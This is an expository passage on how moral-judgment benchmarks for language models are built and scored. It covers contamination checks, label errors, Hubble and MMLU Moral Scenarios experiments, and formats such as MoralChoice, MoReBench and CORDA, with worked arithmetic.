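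*Watermarking* puts the marker into the items' wording. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), a language model rephrases each question with a hidden statistical preference for certain words. A model trained on the questions acquires some of that preference, which a test can detect. Contamination was easier to detect when the training data contained more copies of the questions or the watermark was stronger. Models that had not seen the questions gave results no different from chance. Accuracy on the science questions in the experiment stayed about the same after rephrasing. Rephrased moral items would also need new human labels.

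### A simulated leak of 300 questions

In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) tested several checks for leaked benchmark items on models whose exposure to those items they controlled. They ran eight experiments, one for each combination of four open models and two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a short passage.

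In each experiment, they sampled 600 questions that the model had answered wrongly and that it found more surprising than average, which made earlier exposure less likely. They then continued the model's training on 300 of these questions, going through them ten times, and kept the other 300 out. A perfect check would flag all of the first 300 and none of the rest. They compared five checks:

- Semi-half keeps only the last seven words of the question and flags the item if the model still picks the right answer.
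- Permutation flags the item if the original order of the four options is the most probable of the 24 possible orders.
- Permutation-R does the same with half of the orders, to save computation.
- Permutation-Q compares the 12 ordered pairs of options and flags the item if the first two options in their original order are the most probable pair.
- N-gram has the model write each option, given the question and the options before it, and flags the item if at least one of the four closely matches the original.

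The table gives each check's *F1 score*, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged items that had leaked) with *recall* (the share of leaked items that the check flagged). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Benchmark and model | Semi-half | Permutation | Permutation-R | Permutation-Q | N-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 88.2 |
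| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| MMLU, Gemma-7B | 68.6 | 85.1 | 84.1 | 83.5 | 82.9 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| HellaSwag, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 | 94.9 | 99.8 |
| HellaSwag, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 87.9 | 96.0 |
| HellaSwag, Gemma-7B | 71.0 | 96.2 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
| HellaSwag, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 96.8 | 100.0 |

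Flagging every item would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7. Semi-half scored lower than that in four of the eight experiments. N-gram had the highest F1 score in five. It needs only the model's written output, so auditors can use it on commercial models. Flagging an item if either of two checks flagged it usually lowered the F1 score, because it added false alarms.

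N-gram was almost perfect on HellaSwag but much less precise on MMLU, where it flagged between 25% and 41% of the questions that the researchers had kept out of training. Hidayat and colleagues then ran it on the complete MMLU test set with models as their developers released them, and it flagged 35% of the questions for a DeepSeek model. A false-alarm rate like the one in the simulation could account for all of these flags. The false-alarm rate may be lower for models that haven't recently been trained on 300 MMLU questions, but the 35% is still weak evidence of a leak.

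Hidayat and colleagues also produced a cleaned version of MMLU by removing 6,547 of its 14,042 questions. They removed a question if the check flagged it for at least one model and that model answered it correctly. Scores fell on the cleaned version, but this rule would lower scores even without contamination. If a model scores 70% and the check flags a random fifth of the questions, removing the flagged questions it answered correctly takes out 14% of the test and lowers the score to 65%. When they removed flagged questions regardless of the answer, scores went up. Their study shows how well the checks find leaked questions, but not how much leaks raised the models' scores.

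Models also got many flagged questions wrong. Accuracy on them ranged from 39% for the DeepSeek model to 96% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of those questions were probably false alarms. Others may have been in the training data without their answers, or in a form that let the model learn the wording but not which option to choose.

### Why moral questions cause false alarms

Moral Scenarios had the most flagged questions of any MMLU subject. Hidayat and colleagues attribute this mainly to false alarms, because the check had performed poorly on this subject in their simulation. Every Moral Scenarios question describes two acts and offers the same four answers: both are wrong, only the first is wrong, only the second is wrong, or neither is wrong.

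In the n-gram check, the model writes the options one at a time. By the fourth option, the prompt contains three of the four possible combinations, so a model can work out the last one even if the question was not in its training data. One match is enough for the check to flag the item. A model trained on even one other question in this format may reproduce all four options.

The similarity measure makes this worse. It is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and the check accepts scores of 0.75 or more. By the usual formula, "Wrong, Wrong" and "Wrong, Not wrong" have a similarity of 0.8, so the model can write the incorrect option and still be counted as remembering the correct one.

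Permutation checks, which treat a model's preference for the original order of the answer options as evidence of contamination, fail when every question lists its options in the same order. A model that has learned the format will assign the highest probability to that order, even for a question written after the model was trained. This would happen with "True, False" or with the fixed pair of answers in ETHICS.

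Auditors could estimate the false-alarm rate by writing new Moral Scenarios questions and running the same check on them. If the check flags 60% of the public questions and 55% of the new ones, nearly all the public flags come from the format. Auditors could also have the model complete the scenarios instead of the options, because the scenarios differ from one question to the next.

### Agreement with wrong labels

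Agreement with wrong labels may also be a sign that a model has memorised the benchmark file, since a model that judges well should disagree with them. Suppose 10% of the labels in a yes/no benchmark are wrong. A perfect judge scores 90%. If it has also memorised a random 30% of the labels and repeats them, it scores 100% on those items and 90% on the rest, or 93% overall. It also matches the wrong label on 30% of the mislabeled items, whereas a perfect judge that hasn't memorised any labels would match none.

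Real models also make mistakes of their own, and some of these match wrong labels by chance. Let m be the share of labels that the model has memorised and a its accuracy on the rest. It matches correct labels at a rate of c = m + (1 − m)a, and wrong labels at a rate of w = m + (1 − m)(1 − a). Adding the two gives

m = c + w − 1

A model that matches 96.5% of the correct labels and 33.5% of the wrong ones would have memorised the labels of 30% of the items. Its accuracy on the other items would be 95%.

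This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. An unexposed model can produce the same figures if it shares the annotators' biases or misreads the same sentences. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that larger image classifiers reproduced wrong test labels more often than smaller ones did. It argues that the larger classifiers were better at learning systematic errors in the labels, and that this was not ordinary overfitting.

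Two kinds of control items would distinguish models that memorized the labels from models that share the annotators' biases. The first kind is an unpublished item with the same trap as a mislabeled one. For example, if annotators misread an idiom, the unpublished item uses that idiom in another story. The second kind is a public item that the builders labeled by flipping a coin. Shared bias doesn't help a model match random labels, so only a model that has seen the file will match them more than half the time. The table compares three otherwise perfect judges.

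| Judge | Score with 10% wrong labels | Match with wrong labels | Mistakes on new items with the same traps | Match with coin-flip labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure, no shared bias | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Has memorised 30% of labels | 93% | 30% | 0% | 65% |
| Shares 30% of the annotators' mistakes | 93% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

If a benchmark included 100 items with labels chosen by coin flip, a model that had not seen them in training would match 65 or more of the labels about 0.2% of the time. Builders would have to add these items before releasing the benchmark, leave them out of the score and keep the list of them private.

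For existing benchmarks, auditors have to use the label errors already there. More errors allow a more precise estimate of how often a model matches them. If a model matches 6 of 20 wrong labels, the 95% interval for its true rate is 15% to 52%, but if it matches 60 of 200, the interval is 24% to 37%. The causes of the errors also matter. Misclicks are almost as useful as randomly assigned labels, but few can have passed the filter in ETHICS. If each worker clicked the wrong button 5% of the time, four out of five would do so on about 3 items in 100,000. The wrong labels that remain in ETHICS are therefore mostly ones that several workers agreed on, and a model might give the same wrong answers without having seen the labels.

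Scruples may suit the test better. The program that extracted its verdicts misread some comments, and many stories have few verdicts, so some labels probably differ from what the readers wrote. A model that reproduced these errors would probably have seen the benchmark file, because a model that had memorized only the Reddit thread would give the readers' verdicts.

### How much contamination raises a score

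The Hubble models also give the best available measurements of how much contamination raises scores, because each contaminated model has a clean twin. Wei and colleagues built test sets of 500 questions, 30% of which the contaminated model had seen in training, and compared its scores with its twin's. The table gives the typical error in the contaminated model's score, in percentage points. For this comparison, they report no single-copy figure for WinoGrande, the two-answer test, or for PopQA, which asks for short factual answers in the model's own words.

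| Copies of each seen item in training | MMLU | WinoGrande | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | – | – |
| 16 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 4.6 | 24.0 |

A web crawler that finds a benchmark file collects all of it rather than 30%. On that assumption, the errors would be about three times as large, up to 6 points on MMLU for one copy and about 15 points on WinoGrande for the largest numbers of copies. WinoGrande is probably the better guide for yes/no moral items, because a model can guess half of them correctly, which leaves less room for memorization to raise its score.

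The effect also depends on how hard the items are for the model. When the training data contained many copies of easy MMLU questions, the score was off by only 0.5 points, since the model would have answered them correctly anyway. With hard questions, it was off by 29.2 points. A model that would score 92% on a moral benchmark without contamination can gain at most 8 points from it. Under exact-match scoring in groups of four, where all four answers must be right, the same model would get about 72% of the groups right if its errors were independent, so it could gain up to 28 points.

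These figures come from models with 8 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Commercial models differ from them in ways that have opposite effects on memorisation. Larger Hubble models memorised items from fewer copies, but models trained on more text memorised them less. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble models. In the Hubble experiments, items added only in the first quarter of training left no measurable trace by the end, while items added in the last quarter left a stronger trace than the same items spread evenly throughout training.

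*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that including a single copy of a test set in the training data was enough to lower a model's loss on that test set below the estimated minimum for training on uncontaminated data. The models had at most 344 million parameters, and a lower loss on the test set's text doesn't always mean more correct answers.

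Developers could correct for contamination by deliberately adding some test items to the training data, a method that Wei and colleagues call *spiking*. Because they know which of these items the model has seen, they can measure how memorisation affects the results of a likelihood test and convert those results into probabilities of exposure. They also use another language model to estimate the probability that the first model would have answered each item correctly without exposure. If the model answers an item correctly, the probability of exposure is 80%, and its chance of being right without exposure is 60%, the item counts for 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 points instead of 1.

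The method Wei and colleagues tested reduced the typical error on MMLU from 13.1 to 1.8 points at the highest exposure, and from 6.4 to 1.4 at 16 copies. With a single copy, it increased the error from 1.8 to 2.3. The likelihood test needs about ten planted items, but estimating how the model would have answered takes several hundred. Wei and colleagues tested only exact copies. Outsiders can't use the method without the developer's help.

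### Exposure of moral benchmarks

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that contamination could invalidate the results of moral benchmarks. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured its effect on ETHICS, Scruples, Moral Stories or MoralChoice scores, although items from most of these benchmarks are likely in models' training data.

| Benchmark | How models may have seen it | What is known about inflation |
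|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, crowd-written items | public files with labels; reuse in other datasets | unmeasured |
| ETHICS long stories and Scruples | public files; Reddit threads with verdicts | unmeasured |
| Moral Stories | public files; reuse in the Commonsense Norm Bank | unmeasured; many scores are already close to 100% |
| MoralChoice | public files | thought to be low, but unmeasured |
| MMLU Moral Scenarios | public files without a canary string | many flags, mostly attributed to the answer format |
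| *MORABLES* | fables published with their morals | unmeasured; altered fables address it only in part |

MoralChoice's builders wrote new dilemmas for it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) chose the benchmark for this reason, since models' training data probably includes a great deal about trolley problems and overcrowded lifeboats. However, MoralChoice has been public since 2023, so models may since have trained on its dilemmas too.

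Reddit stories are the clearest case of likely exposure. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used public posts from the forum to test how models' verdicts change with the way a dilemma is presented. A model that had memorized a post's original verdict could change its answer less on that post than on a new story. Some models have answered with the forum's abbreviation, which shows familiarity with the forum but not memorization of any particular post. Recent models' modest scores on Scruples suggest that they haven't memorized most of its verdicts, or at least that the prompts didn't elicit them.

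The high scores on short ETHICS items are harder to interpret because models may have memorised some of the labels. If GPT-4.1 had memorised none, its 96% would be its real rate of agreement with the annotators. If it had memorised a random half, it could get the same score by agreeing on only 92% of the rest, and if it had memorised 80%, by agreeing on only 80% of the rest. A few hundred new scenarios, written and labelled under the original instructions, would be enough to distinguish no memorisation from 80% memorisation.

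## Rebuilding moral benchmarks for language models

Correcting labels and removing duplicates improves a benchmark without changing the kind of questions it contains. Researchers have also tried new question formats, new scoring methods and secret test items. These changes reduce one kind of error but often introduce another.

### One story per question

Moral Scenarios, the moral task in MMLU, has 895 questions in the item-level results collected in Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios*. Each question gives two short stories and asks in which of them the main character does something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards as of 2020. In an example from *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), a paper on prompting, the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in the first story and in the suburbs in the second. The model must pick one of four coded answers, and the right one here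 is "Not wrong, Wrong". A model could judge both stories correctly and still choose the wrong code.

Corey Morris tested this in *MMLU's Moral Scenarios Benchmark Doesn't Measure What You Think it Measures* (2023). Moral Scenarios had the third-lowest accuracy of the MMLU tasks among the open models on a public leaderboard, even though at least four out of five people had agreed on each story. When Morris split every question into two yes/no questions, each about one story, accuracy was 37% higher and the models ranked in a different order. In the table, "13B" means 13 billion parameters.

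| Model | Two stories, coded answers | One story, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | no better than Vicuna-13B | narrowly ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Stable-Platypus2 13B | best of the 13B models | narrowly behind Firefly |
| Firefly-ziya-13B | below chance | narrowly ahead of Stable-Platypus2 |

Part of the 37% gain comes from the scoring rule, because a paired question gives credit only if both verdicts are right. Morris does not say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. If errors are independent, the rule could explain all of a relative gain, since a model that judges 73% of single stories correctly would get 53% of the pairs right, and 73 is 37% more than 53. Under the same assumption, the rule could explain at most 25 points of a 37-point gain.

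The scoring rule can't explain why Firefly moved from last to slightly ahead of Stable-Platypus2, since squaring two accuracies keeps them in the same order. The coded answers must have hurt some models more than others.

Morris then kept both stories in the question but let GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna-13B answer with a short statement about each. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched its single-story accuracy, and Vicuna-13B recovered 63% of the accuracy it had lost. If a question still counted as correct only when both statements were right, GPT-3.5 Turbo could have matched its single-story accuracy only if it got both stories wrong whenever it got one wrong. Morris therefore probably scored the statements separately, which would account for some of the recovery. He tested only two models because the work was exploratory, and he says the results need further checking, partly because the samples were small.

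In later comments, Morris reports that the gap disappeared with GPT-4 but was still large in Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. It was mostly gone in Gemini 2.5 Flash, though a moderate gap remained when he turned off the model's reasoning. Scores on the original task can therefore be misleading even for fairly recent models.

Single yes/no questions reward giving the same answer every time. If 70% of the stories are harmless, a program that always answers "not wrong" scores 70%. Huang and colleagues found that all three models in their main study scored below such a program on the virtue items of ETHICS. Averaging accuracy on wrong acts with accuracy on harmless acts fixes this, because a program with one fixed answer then scores 50%.

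### Predicting how people divide

A single label hides disagreement. A benchmark can instead ask the model to predict how people's judgments divide, and measure how far the prediction is from the actual votes. If a share p_j of people give answer j and the model predicts q_j, two common measures are

total variation distance = ½ Σ |p_j − q_j|

cross-entropy = −Σ p_j log q_j

With two answers, total variation distance is the gap between the predicted and actual shares for either answer. Suppose 70% of people find an act acceptable and 30% do not.

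| Predicted division | Total variation distance | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 0 | 0.611 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.10 | 0.632 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.29 | 1.389 |

All three predictions favour the majority's answer, so they would score the same on ordinary accuracy. Cross-entropy penalises the third heavily because it gives almost no probability to a view that three people in ten hold. Even the perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.611, so scores need to be compared with a target such as BEST.

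Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, applied total variation distance to stories from the Reddit forum behind Scruples. They collected 22,451 stories posted between July and December 2024, with 684,360 direct replies, and kept only the replies that cleared or blamed the story's author. They state that these replies make up 98.6% of all verdicts, but the two shares they report, 63% and 27%, add to 90%.

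GPT-4o-mini then retold each story without the forum's language or structure. The researchers asked it three times whether each retelling seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly across five levels of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%.

Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's o1 differed from the human share by 23 percentage points on average. The gap was 24 points for o3-mini, 25 for GPT-4o-mini, and between 29 and 34 for the other seven models. Mixing answers from all the models gave a gap of 22 points. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender didn't narrow the gap.

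The gap was small when people agreed, but it rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the mixed panel on the most contested dilemmas. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high. The next table shows how two simple strategies would perform, assuming the dilemmas are evenly spread within each level.

| Agreement among people | Gap if a judge always gives the majority's verdict | Gap if a program always splits its answers evenly |
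|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 5 points | 45 points |
| 80–90% | 15 | 35 |
| 70–80% | 25 | 25 |
| 60–70% | 35 | 15 |
| 50–60% | 45 | 5 |
| Average | 25 | 25 |

A judge who identified every majority correctly would also show a decline, and it would be steeper than the models'. The decline is therefore evidence that the models' answers vary too little, but it is not evidence that the models misunderstand contested stories. A program that split its answers evenly regardless of the story would match GPT-4o-mini's average and do better than seven of the ten models.

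Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. The ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the models' mentions of values but only 35.2% of people's. They therefore added values to the prompt, sampled according to how often people had mentioned them on the same topic. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most contested dilemmas.

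This result needs a test on new dilemmas. The researchers drew the values from every human rationale in the dataset, including those about the dilemmas on which they tested the method. The gap of 5 points is also smaller than we would expect from even a perfect predictor whose answers were independent, since two independent sets of 32 answers from the same population would differ by about 10 points on an evenly divided dilemma. The program that always splits evenly also has a gap of 5 points.

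### Recognising a post and remembering its verdict

The retelling and filtering were meant to prevent models from recalling the forum's verdicts, but a model may have memorised a post's verdict even if it cannot identify the post's source. The filter checks whether a retelling sounds like the forum, and GPT-4o-mini had already removed the features that would make it sound that way. A tested model could still associate the plot, such as someone refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, with the readers' verdict. The Hubble experiments with paraphrased biographies showed that rewording does not reliably block recall.

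The filter can also discard stories that no model has memorised, because a new story about a family quarrel may resemble the forum's posts. Russo and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini for the filter, so it does not show which stories the other nine models would have recognised.

The dates of the posts protect better against train-test overlap, because a model whose training data ended before July 2024 cannot have learned the verdicts on these stories, though newer models could have. Another check would be to remove the facts that decide each case. If a model still predicted the votes, it would probably have memorized them.

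The procedure also introduces label noise, because readers voted on the original stories but the models judged the retellings. If GPT-4o-mini left out a detail that mattered to the readers, the votes no longer fit the retelling. New judgments of a random sample of retellings would show how often this happened.

### Clear and ambiguous items

Another approach is to separate the items on which people should agree from real dilemmas, and score the two groups differently. MoralChoice, introduced in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), has 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios.

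GPT-4 wrote the low-ambiguity scenarios in batches of 25. It was prompted with a rule of common morality, such as "Do not kill", and told to write one action that follows the rule and a clearly worse one that breaks it. In the high-ambiguity scenarios, both actions break some rule. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. Human annotators recorded which of ten moral rules each action breaks.

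On the clear items, a model's score is how often it picks the better action. The ambiguous items have no correct answer, so the researchers measure how certain and how consistent the model is. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, a summary of the project, defines certainty as how reliably a model picks the same action when asked repeatedly, regardless of how confident it sounds.

Both measures are necessary. Suppose one model chooses to help the mother half the time, however the question is worded, and another always chooses whichever action comes first. If researchers present the actions in both orders, both models help her in 50% of the answers, but only the first is undecided. Shaw and colleagues averaged over both orders in their experiments with irrelevant text. This stops a preference for the first option from distorting the average, but it also hides the preference.

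Separate scoring keeps disagreement among people from counting as a model's mistake, but it also makes the benchmark depend on how its builders sort the items. MoralChoice sorts them by how they were written, so a dilemma on which 90% of people would agree still counts as ambiguous. Without human votes on the ambiguous items, nobody can tell whether a model's strong preference is overconfident or matches a consensus. The project summary suggests that fine-tuning on human preferences may give models such strong preferences even where common morality has no obvious answer.

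The clear items now barely distinguish strong models from one another, since GPT-4.1 already chose the rule-following action almost every time. They are still useful as a safety check, because any failure on them is likely to be a real mistake.

### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) grades how a model reasons, so it doesn't need a correct verdict. It has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria, with at least 20 criteria per scenario. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, and a second expert reviewed each set. A criterion might require the answer to identify someone the decision affects or to explain a trade-off between two duties. The person who wrote each criterion also gave it a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important).

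A response earns credit for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding negative ones. If a scenario's criteria are weighted +3, +2 and −3, a response that meets only the first earns 3 points for meeting it and 3 for avoiding the last, which is 6 of 8 possible points, or 75%.

A language model decides whether a response meets each criterion, so the grader's mistakes put a new limit on the score. To measure them, the researchers had two experts independently grade responses from three models to 100 scenarios. The experts' kappa was 0.75. If responses met about half of the criteria, the experts agreed on 87.5% of judgments. An ideal grader would then match a randomly chosen expert between 87.5% and 93.3% of the time.

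The automated graders did worse than that. The researchers calculated each grader's macro F1 separately for the three models and for two types of scenario, then reported the lowest of the five results. GPT-5 scored 77.5% and the openly available GPT-oss-120b scored 76.3%. Grading cost $156 with GPT-5 and $1.91 with GPT-oss-120b, so the researchers used the cheaper model.

Some of GPT-oss-120b's apparent errors are actually mistakes by the expert. If expert and grader errors are independent, each expert is wrong on about 7% of criteria and the grader on about 20%. A response that handled every criterion correctly would then score about 80%, and a 10-point difference between two models would shrink to about 6. The grader's real error rate may be lower, since 76.3% is its worst result. Random mistakes largely average out over thousands of criteria, but a grader biased towards a certain style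 would change the ranking.

The benchmark's human baseline is also low. For 30 scenarios, one group of experts wrote high-quality answers of about 500 words, and a second group wrote equally good answers that argued for the opposite decision. The two sets of answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55. The published formula gives scores from −1 to 1, but the accompanying text describes a scale from 0 to 100, so 0.53 could mean that the answers handled either 53% or about 77% of the criteria correctly, by weight. A short answer can't easily cover 20 or more criteria, however good its reasoning.

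The researchers take the similar scores as evidence that the criteria don't favour one decision over the other. With only 30 answers in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in scores runs from about −0.09 to 0.05, so a moderate bias is possible.

Longer responses have more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families, the smallest model had the highest score, perhaps because it wrote out more of its reasoning. A second version of the score corrects for length by multiplying the original score by 1,000 and dividing by the average response length in characters. A 500-word answer has roughly 3,000 characters, so this correction would cut the score of the experts' best answers by about two-thirds.

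Across 14 reasoning models, the average response satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. The first kind may be easier to satisfy, because a response can meet a negative criterion by leaving something out but must say something specific to meet a positive one. Comparing models within each category is therefore safer than comparing scores across categories.

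### Private and regularly replaced items

None of these formats prevents contamination by itself. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' moral competence between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 66 used fixed test cases, which later models may have trained on.

One way to reduce train-test overlap is to keep some test items private. *MoReBench* makes 500 scenarios public and reserves the other 500 as a private test set. But many of its scenarios come from two existing collections, DailyDilemmas and AIRiskDilemmas, so a model's training data may include the source of a private scenario, even if it doesn't include the scoring criteria. Newly written items would give stronger protection.

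Private items make label errors harder to find, because outsiders can't read them. The builders could let an independent team relabel a random sample and publish only the error rate. Testing a commercial model also sends the questions, though not the labels, to its developer, so private items don't stay completely private.

Replacing the test items regularly limits how long a leak can affect scores. Forum stories are a cheap source of new items. Russo and colleagues collected an average of about 3,700 new stories a month, of which 270 passed their filter. With 270 items, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the test could detect a large effect of memorisation but not a small one.

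New batches of items can differ in label quality. If a model judges 95% of yes/no items correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, it would score 92.3% on a batch with 3% wrong labels and 88.7% on a batch with 7%. Builders can avoid mistaking this drop for a decline in the model by estimating a ceiling for each batch and running one unchanged model on both the old and new items.

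Snoswell and colleagues also describe studies that generate new dilemmas during the test. The model being tested can't have memorised these, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a good answer. If another language model writes both the dilemma and the answer, its mistakes become label errors that no person has checked.

### The objection that moral benchmarks have no ground truth

Some critics think better items cannot solve the main problem. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that a benchmark for how ethical a system is cannot exist. They recommend talking about values instead, because researchers then have to specify which values they mean and whose. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat and colleagues (2022) make a related objection to Delphi, that a system trained on crowd judgments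 presents a record of what some people think as verdicts on what is right.

The objection applies to much of the field. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 52 of the 69 papers compared models with a reference answer. Only 10 checked whether a model's verdict was reasonable, regardless of whether it matched that answer.

One reply is to claim only that a benchmark tests knowledge of a particular population's moral standards. The questions in Moral Scenarios concern ordinary American standards in 2020, so a survey of Americans can show whether a label is correct. This makes label error and the noise ceiling meaningful without any assumption about moral truth, but it does not explain why a model should follow American standards from 2020.

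A second reply is that people agree about many cases. Almost nobody, for example, thinks it acceptable to pack a live dog into a suitcase. Benchmark builders could accept any answer that a sizeable share of people hold. If people split 70 to 30 on an item, both answers would count as correct; if they split 97 to 3, only the majority's would. But items that accept both answers provide no information about the model, and if half the items accepted both answers, guessing would score 75%.

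The third reply is to state the values in the question. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 dilemmas about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources and similar subjects. The model first decides what to do without guidance, and then with a ranked list of moral rules, such as minimising harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. The list determines the best action, so no survey is needed to identify a mistake. In one dilemma, Command-R 7B chose to push a maintenance worker off a burning building to save four prototype robots, although its instructions ranked humans first.

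The score gives higher-ranked rules more weight. In the simplest version, three rules have weights of 4, 2 and 1, so a response that satisfies only the top rule scores 4/7 and one that satisfies only the other two scores 3/7.

Singh and colleagues tested ten small and medium-sized models on every combination of dilemma and ranking. Depending on the model, 24% to 28% of the choices were right without a ranking, and another 47% to 60% became right with one. The remaining 14% to 27% were wrong both times. All ten models usually chose to pull a lever that diverts a trolley from five people to one. When saving the five required pushing someone onto the tracks, nine of the ten refused in most runs, even when following the ranking meant minimising deaths.

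When the models received the list, about half of their choices changed from wrong to right, but the weighted score rose by only 0.013 to 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each corrected choice must therefore have gained only about 0.1 or less on average. The share of best choices is easier to interpret than the weighted score.

Stating the values also makes *CORDA* a test of whether a model follows a given ranking, whatever the ranking's merits. A model that won't kill a healthy patient for organs loses points if the ranking requires it to minimise deaths, though many people would prefer such a model. Refusing to answer counts as choosing to do nothing, which affected GPT-oss-20b most because it refused 19% of prompts. The dilemmas are also public, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that models may have been trained on similar trolley problems.

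### What to report with a score

Reporting a few more numbers would let readers tell apart most of the faults in a benchmark score. The table uses an invented benchmark with 1,000 yes/no test items in 250 groups of four.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise ceiling, with its interval | 97%, from 94.8% to 98.3%; reviewers found 12 wrong labels in a random 400 |
| Score on single items, beside any exact-match score | 92.0% of items, 74% of groups |
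| Overlap rate | 8% of test items have a near-duplicate in the training set |
| Score on the clean subset | 91.5% of the other 920 items |
| Prompt | full text, permitted answers, any solved examples, and how a program read the replies |

For a model that was not fine-tuned on the benchmark, the overlap rate should be the share of items that a contamination check flags, reported alongside the check's false-alarm rate. A benchmark that scores predicted votes should report BEST and the results of simple baselines, and one that grades reasoning should report the grader's error rate.

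Researchers should report their prompts as carefully as they report their figures. Morris found that different groups had run the same benchmark in many different ways, and recommends publishing every full prompt in a reusable file. Researchers should also report how many replies they could not read. Huang and colleagues excluded such replies from their accuracy figures, which made little difference in their main study because only 16 of 3,600 were unreadable.

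In the example, if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', correcting the 92.0% score for label errors gives a true accuracy of 94.7%. Given the uncertainty in the ceiling alone, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 93.5% to 96.9%, so another model that scores one point higher on a different sample of items may not be better.
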